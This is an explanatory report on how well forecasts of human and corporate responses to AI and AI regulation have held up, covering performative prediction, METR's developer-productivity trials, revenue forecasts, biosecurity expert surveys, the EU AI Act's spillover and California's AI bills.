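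A forecaster can get around a jump by choosing forecasts partly at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that some forecasts will always match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. In the inspection example, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50%. Compliance would be 100% about half the time and zero the rest, so the average outcome would be about 50%, as forecast, but each forecast would be wrong by about 50 points. Perdomo stresses this weakness, showing that forecasts can pass strict tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A legislature that wants to know what one law will do therefore cannot rely on averages, though a company that makes millions of predictions about individuals may be able to.

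A forecaster can also know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would need to know how people react to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

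### Refitting a forecast after people respond

In practice, forecasters who don't know how people will react publish a forecast, watch what happens and try again. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt worked out when this succeeds. Their analysis drops the usual machine-learning assumption that a model's predictions do not affect the data. A bank, for example, may predict that an applicant is likely to default and charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ.

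A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The bank could refit it to the new data and get the same model back. Refitting converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the penalty for errors: γ is how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point, and β is how quickly its slope changes with the data. For a forecast of one number with a penalty equal to the squared error, γ/β is 1. Refitting therefore converges if a change of one percentage point in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point.

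Two invented examples show what happens on either side of that limit. In both, a regulator each year publishes the previous year's actual compliance rate as its new forecast.

In the first, a fifth of companies always comply, and others are more willing to comply if they expect their rivals to. Actual compliance is 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast. In the second, the regulator cuts inspections when it forecasts high compliance, so companies comply less. Actual compliance is 1 − 1.5 × forecast, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

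| Year | Companies follow rivals: forecast | Companies follow rivals: actual | Companies exploit fewer inspections: forecast | Companies exploit fewer inspections: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.0625 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.4125 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4125 | 0.406 | 0 | 1 |

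When companies follow their rivals, the forecast's distance from 0.4 halves every year, so repeated refitting converges on 0.4. When companies take advantage of reduced inspections, each forecast is one and a half times as far from 0.4 as the one before, on the opposite side. From the sixth year, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

The second example has the same correct forecast, 0.4, because 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, but the regulator never reaches it. The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to depend on a series of corrected forecasts converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that the theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists.

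The regulator could find 0.4 by correcting only part of its error each year. If it publishes the midpoint between last year's forecast and last year's result, its forecasts run 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398. It could also draw a straight line through the first two years' results and solve for the forecast that matches its own outcome. Both methods work only if companies respond in the same way each year, and a change in the law could alter how they respond (the Lucas critique). Both are also slow, because a regulator using annual figures would need several years to learn how developers respond.

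A stable forecast can still be a bad one to act on. A bank that predicts many defaults in one group and charges it high interest will see many defaults, so its data will keep confirming the prediction. It never learns how many borrowers would have repaid at a lower rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. In the first compliance example, 0.4 is the only correct forecast, but publishing 0.9 would raise compliance to 0.65. A regulator that cares more about safety than accuracy might be tempted to exaggerate, but this would work only until companies noticed the forecasts were always too high and stopped believing them.

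### Goodhart's law and anticipation

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure loses its meaning once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in the 1970s while discussing monetary policy. Perdomo and colleagues simulate an example in which loan applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer to a bank. Their scores improve, but they are as likely to default as before.

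Tests of AI models have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks lose their value as developers optimise for them and test questions leak into training data. If a government required a minimum benchmark score for safety, developers could train for the test without making their models much safer, even if nobody had published a forecast.

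A performative forecast changes the behaviour it predicts, whereas Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops tracking what it is supposed to measure. Both can happen at once. A forecast that 80% of employers will post bias audits might persuade more of them to post one, and some of those audits might be worthless. Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics covers both cases, because using a model can change either the details people report or the outcomes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts their approach with models of gaming that start from what each person stands to gain. For a new law, a forecaster usually has to start from what companies stand to gain, because nobody has yet observed how they respond.

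Anticipation means that people act before a rule takes effect because they expect it. The economists Estrella and Fuhrer explain that forward-looking people base their decisions partly on their own forecasts of future policy. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is a likely example, since it dates from the month before the law took effect. Anthropic could prepare using just the text of the law, without a published forecast of how many companies would comply.

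People can also prepare for a rule that takes effect late or never does. A company that prepared for the European Union's high-risk duties before the EU postponed them was responding to a deadline that later changed. A forecaster therefore needs to know what companies expected at the time, which may differ from what the law finally required.

Anticipation becomes performative when a published forecast changes what developers expect. If a well-known forecaster gives a bill a 90% chance of passing, developers may start to comply early. Their compliance could then make the bill look cheaper to comply with and help it pass. A researcher would separate the forecast's effect from the bill's by comparing developers who saw the forecast with similar ones who knew only about the bill.

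### Whether anyone in AI reads the forecasts

All this matters little if AI developers and officials ignore forecasts of their behaviour. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a bare probability does not show how a decision would change it. This is a general judgement, not one based on data about who reads AI forecasts, but the field does usually produce forecasts of that kind. They suggest forecasting what would happen under different policies. If this works, more officials will act on forecasts, and forecasts will more often change the behaviour they predict.

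A forecast can change behaviour even if few people read it. If one official reads that compliance will be low and doubles the number of inspections, every company under the rule is affected, including those that have never heard of the forecast. The objection that developers do not believe forecasts is therefore weaker than it seems. A stronger objection is that the officials, investors and executives who can change developers' incentives also ignore forecasts.

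*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's three grades of performativity, which are useful for sorting the evidence. People may merely use a model, behave differently because of it, or behave in ways that make the world more like the model. The standard example of the third is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price), which became more accurate because traders relied on it.

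*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, shows how much these grades can differ. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the scenario's writers as saying that they were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen. Some critics feared that publishing the scenario would help to bring those events about. Commentators argued over whether remarks by the US vice president, JD Vance, about a possible pause in AI development showed that it was having an effect. Even if Vance took the scenario seriously, that would be evidence only of use. To show a change in behaviour, someone would have to identify a decision that he or another official would otherwise have made differently.

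A laboratory experiment shows that repeated predictions can change what people do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose five times between taking one box and taking two. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI did not learn from their choices. When it always predicted two boxes, more participants came to take two and its accuracy rose, but its accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one.

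This is weak evidence about regulation, partly because no companies took part. Participants may also have been responding to the results of a prediction, as companies would respond to extra inspections, rather than to the prediction itself. In the standard version of this puzzle, one box is empty whenever the predictor expects people to take both, so someone who keeps finding it empty has a good reason to take both boxes even with no faith in the AI.

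A city could test a forecast's direct effect on employers covered by a law like New York's rule on hiring algorithms. It would send 400 randomly chosen employers a letter explaining the law and include an honest forecast of compliance in half the letters. If 20% of the employers who received the forecast then posted an audit, compared with 10% of the others, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Researchers would also have to read the audits, in case the forecast had only led to more worthless ones.

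There are too few leading AI developers for such an experiment. For them, the best evidence would be dated internal documents, such as a compliance budget that a company revised after reading a forecast of what its rivals would do. The indirect effect is easier to test. A regulator could ask its staff to record how many inspections they plan, once before they see a compliance forecast and once after. If the numbers never change, the forecast is not affecting companies through inspections, and if it turns out to be wrong, that is probably not because it changed their behaviour.

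## How accurate forecasts of behaviour have been

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast what would happen in AI in 2025, and 421 people answered. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, give these scores:

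| Type of risk | Forecast chance of a higher rating | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | Raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Raised | 0.49 |
| Acting without human control | 65% | Raised | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge a forecaster by. The fourth question shows a problem specific to forecasts about companies. OpenAI controlled the ratings, and when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, nobody could score the forecast. A forecaster who relies on a company's own measure should say beforehand how to settle the question if the company drops that measure.

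### Scoring a conditional forecast

Forecasts about governance are usually conditional. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a large developer will leave a state if its legislature passes an AI bill. If the bill fails, the forecast can't be scored, whether or not the developer leaves.

Even if the bill passes, scoring these forecasts doesn't show which forecaster understood its effect. Suppose both gave a 30% chance that a developer would leave if the bill passed. If it failed, the first gave a 5% chance and the second still gave 30%. The first thinks the bill drives developers away and the second thinks it makes no difference, but they get the same score once the bill passes.

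A pair of accurate conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to suspend a model after it has caused trouble, so a forecaster may correctly expect more accidents in years with a suspension than in years without one, even if suspensions don't cause accidents.

Random assignment solves both problems. If researchers toss a coin to decide which of several hundred tasks a measure applies to, they can see what happens with and without it, and score a forecast of the difference.

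### METR's experiment with programmers

METR ran an experiment between February and June 2025 to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

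Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Listing the tasks first matters because developers with AI might otherwise have split their work into more and smaller tasks, which would look like extra output. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

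METR also described the design to outside experts and asked them to predict the result. It offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy and about a third up to $100.

| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
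| Measured | +19% |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a margin of error running from 2% to 39% slower. Even with that uncertainty, every group's forecast was far off. The economists missed by 58 percentage points, while a forecast of no effect would have missed by 19.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without it (1 would be a perfect match). But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and their estimates barely changed after they finished the study. People who know their own work well can therefore be confident and wrong when surveyed about how much a tool helps them.

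Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to beginners, small new projects or later models.

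In the recordings METR analysed, developers still used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they were allowed to. A forecaster who assumed that people use a tool only if it saves them time would have got this wrong. People's beliefs about a tool predict whether they will use it, or protest when they lose it, better than its measured effect does.

### Developers who would not work without AI

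In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February and warned that they were unreliable:

| | Change in completion time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
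| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

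The time savings METR measures can depend heavily on which tasks developers keep out of the experiment. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, METR measures a cut of only 5%.

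METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The experiment's design also relied on a forecast that developers would let chance decide whether they could use AI. Enough of them accepted this in early 2025, but by the end of the year too few did. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or choosing the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might make even more of them refuse to join.

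### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a useful check on forecasts of user behaviour because it records what customers paid for instead of what they said. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The forecasts about customers and users follow, along with the revenue question from the 2025 survey. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales projected over a year.

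| Outcome | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
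| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet known |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This ranking covers progress in general and rests largely on test scores, so it is weaker evidence about who best predicts customers' behaviour. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast fast progress, greatly underestimated revenue. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast may turn out too high.

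Part of the survey's error came from old data. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old data explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose mostly because respondents expected revenue to keep growing at its past rate, but growth sped up.

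The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny. This seems to be one reason they predicted a top score of 62% when the actual one was 82%. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Fast adoption therefore does not necessarily bring an equally fast change in public opinion or jobs.

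### What safeguards would do about biological risk

The outcomes predicted by the forecasts above have since been measured. Forecasts of catastrophic misuse are more important but much harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance, under various assumptions, that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

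| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models would be a ban on publishing the weights of the most advanced models and protection against users who try to trick models into giving dangerous answers. The major economies would also require companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove about 90% of the added risk. That is partly a forecast of behaviour, since it assumes that companies would carry out the checks and that most people turned away would not find another route.

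Nobody can test this forecast yet, because 2028 has not arrived and developers still publish the weights of very capable models, which means the condition about closed models does not hold. Even if the condition held, we would learn almost nothing from one year, because an epidemic would be very unlikely with or without the safeguards. Over a century at these rates, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 72% without the safeguards and 33% with them, so even a hundred years of records might not show whether the forecast was right.

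The survey produced one forecast that could be checked quickly. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

### A laboratory trial of AI help

The non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models can help beginners do laboratory work, which is different from answering questions about it. In an eight-week trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), it gave 153 novices laboratory materials and minimal instructions, and randomly chose which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. To succeed, participants had to complete three tasks that are also steps in building a virus.

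Before the results were known, 77 people forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the outcome:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
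| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The difference in the trial was about one person, so it isn't evidence that AI made novices worse, and it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But the result is clearly inconsistent with the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group instead of four.

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst. This holds for success rates, but the two groups' median forecasts of AI's effect, which matters more for policy, were almost equally wrong. The superforecasters' advantage came mostly from knowing how badly novices do in a laboratory, much as METR's developers knew how long their tasks took but not how AI would change that.

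Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, while the forecast was about anyone in 2028. Respondents also predicted what their estimate would be if a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, and the median was 0.7%. Repeating the trial with current models would test both that prediction and their forecast that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026.

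### Whether European rules spread through companies

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would apply parts of the EU's AI Act outside Europe even where the law didn't require it. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of European rules to the rest of the world, either because companies choose to follow them there or because other governments copy them.

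In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, a company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its European version everywhere or make two versions. Suppose an American company would spend $3 million a year maintaining a separate version of its hiring software for customers at home, and would lose $1 million a year by selling them the European one. Selling the European version to everybody would save it $2 million a year. They thought companies were most likely to sell a single version where Europe is a large market, a few companies dominate, and a developer would have to split the two versions early in their development.

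They expected the Brussels effect for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal software, and thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses. They thought the duties most likely to spread included record-keeping, risk management and cybersecurity. They also expected some governments to copy parts of the law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted instead that the Brussels effect would be limited.

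A July 2026 study of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation seemed to support Siegmann and Anderljung, though only about 96 of the companies (3%) both cite the EU AI Act in their public documents and have their headquarters outside the EU. Only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI policy, and 53% of those cited the Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

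The Act covers foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU, so many of these companies are probably legally required to follow it, although Hajdari wrote that they are not. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) distinguishes this direct duty from three other pressures: contracts with customers, the need to show good practice to win European business, and concern about regulators or reputation. An American bank that follows the Act for its customers in Paris is obeying the law, so it is evidence for the prediction only if it gives customers in Ohio the same protection when it could have treated them differently. Citations don't show which of these is happening, or whether anything changed beyond the wording of a policy.

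A better test would compare the same product in several countries. Researchers could check, for instance, whether a hiring tool offers American applicants the same explanations and human review it offers Europeans. The result is hard to predict, since the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American firms responded to earlier European rules on online platforms by making separate versions for Europe.

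CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few governments had copied the Act, though Brazil was moving towards its approach. The prediction of a limited effect therefore looks more accurate so far for laws. Neither prediction has had a fair test on company practice, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement gave more time but did not fix the law. Sinha (2026) reports in *The Spillover Effects of EU’s Digital Deregulation Agenda* that the amendments also exempt medical devices and machinery already covered by other European laws. Medical devices were among the products about which Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident, so the EU may have removed the best test of their forecast.

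### Whether developers leave California

In August 2024 OpenAI warned in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so the forecast could not be tested.

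The nearest available test of whether SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California is SB 53, a narrower law now in force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had their headquarters in California when SB 53 took effect, and none appears to have left because of it. Developers also kept releasing their leading models there. This is evidence against the general claim that AI safety laws drive developers away, but it is little evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties and greater legal risk.

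Counting the companies that left California would not show whether OpenAI's forecast was right either. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that his social network X would move its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A few weeks later he supported SB 1047. Counting X as evidence for the forecast would attribute its move to an AI bill when Musk gave a different reason. The count would also miss founders who started companies in Texas because of California's rules, since those companies never left California.

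### Experts predicting experiments

Behavioural scientists have tested experts' forecasts on many more questions than AI researchers have. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives. They asked 208 academics to predict how hard the participants would work under 15 of these incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and frequently cited academics were no more accurate than the rest.

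Averaging forecasts works well when forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. The economists and machine-learning experts in METR's study made the same mistake, so averaging their forecasts didn't help. Experts also find behaviour harder to predict outside simple tasks. In a 2021 experiment with more than 61,000 gym members, Katherine Milkman and colleagues compared 54 programmes meant to increase exercise, and outside judges could not predict which would work best.

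Forecasts based on published experiments also tend to overstate effects, because measures usually achieve less when governments use them widely. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared small changes (such as reworded letters) tested in academic papers with those that two American "nudge units" had tried on 23 million people. The share of people who took the encouraged action rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the papers and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, since small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and the rest to differences in the measures and trials.

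Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of employers posting a bias audit by nine points in one city trial but has no effect in three others. The average effect across all four trials, just over two points, is a better forecast for the whole city than the nine points from a trial chosen for its good result.

### Language models as simulated respondents

Researchers now also use language models to simulate participants in experiments, which is inexpensive enough to try before passing a rule. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were about as accurate as those of human forecasters or more accurate. The correlation was also high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

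However, the model overestimated the size of the effects, and a correlation doesn't reflect that error. If three reminder letters to employers raise compliance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. A regulator could use those predictions to choose the best letter, but would expect five times the actual increase in compliance.

In another 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Both studies mostly concern what individuals say or choose in a survey. A company deciding whether to report an accident has lawyers, rivals and confidential information, which interviews with the public would not capture. Even a perfect simulation of people's stated expectations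 can be a bad forecast of what happens, as it would have been for the developers in METR's study.

A language model can instead act as a forecaster, searching for evidence and giving a probability without pretending to be anyone. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, looks up recent information and combines the answers of several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison with superforecasters because they normally discuss questions and update their answers, which the test did not let them do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Even a system that beats superforecasters on average may do poorly on a new kind of law, for which there are no earlier responses to look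 up.

### Four kinds of error

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Computers did learn to read scans, as he expected, but he misjudged how hospitals would respond. Explaining his mistake in 2026, he said that cheaper scans had led to more scans because "healthcare is elastic" (quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, 2026). He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people.

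Forecasts can also name the wrong actor, or get the size or timing wrong:

| Error | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | Chinese companies would buy H200 chips once the US allowed it | Beijing limited imports |
| Wrong actor | Other AI groups would decide how soon someone copied GPT-2 | Google gave the copiers free computing time |
| Wrong response | Hospitals would stop needing radiologists | Hospitals did more scans |
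| Wrong response | Project Glasswing's AI tools would reduce maintainers' workload | Maintainers got more reports than they could handle |
| Wrong size | AI would help 27% of novices complete the laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded |
| Wrong size | AI companies' revenue would reach $16 billion | It reached $30.4 billion |
| Wrong timing | AI would match top virologists on a test after 2030 | It did so by April 2025 |

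These are documented cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show which error is most common. Some forecasts also fit more than one row. METR's experts expected AI to save developers a lot of time, and it slowed them down instead. This is an error of size, but it arose because developers spent so much time instructing and checking the AI.

Errors of size and timing are the easiest to reduce, because forecasters can compare earlier predictions with results and adjust. A forecaster whose revenue estimates have been half the true figure for two years can raise the next one. Forecasters couldn't have learned from those comparisons that Beijing might block a sale that Washington had approved. A larger panel wouldn't have helped much either if it was asked only about the buyers. Before estimating anything, forecasters can catch such omissions by listing everyone who could stop or speed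 up the response, including people who might react to the published forecast.
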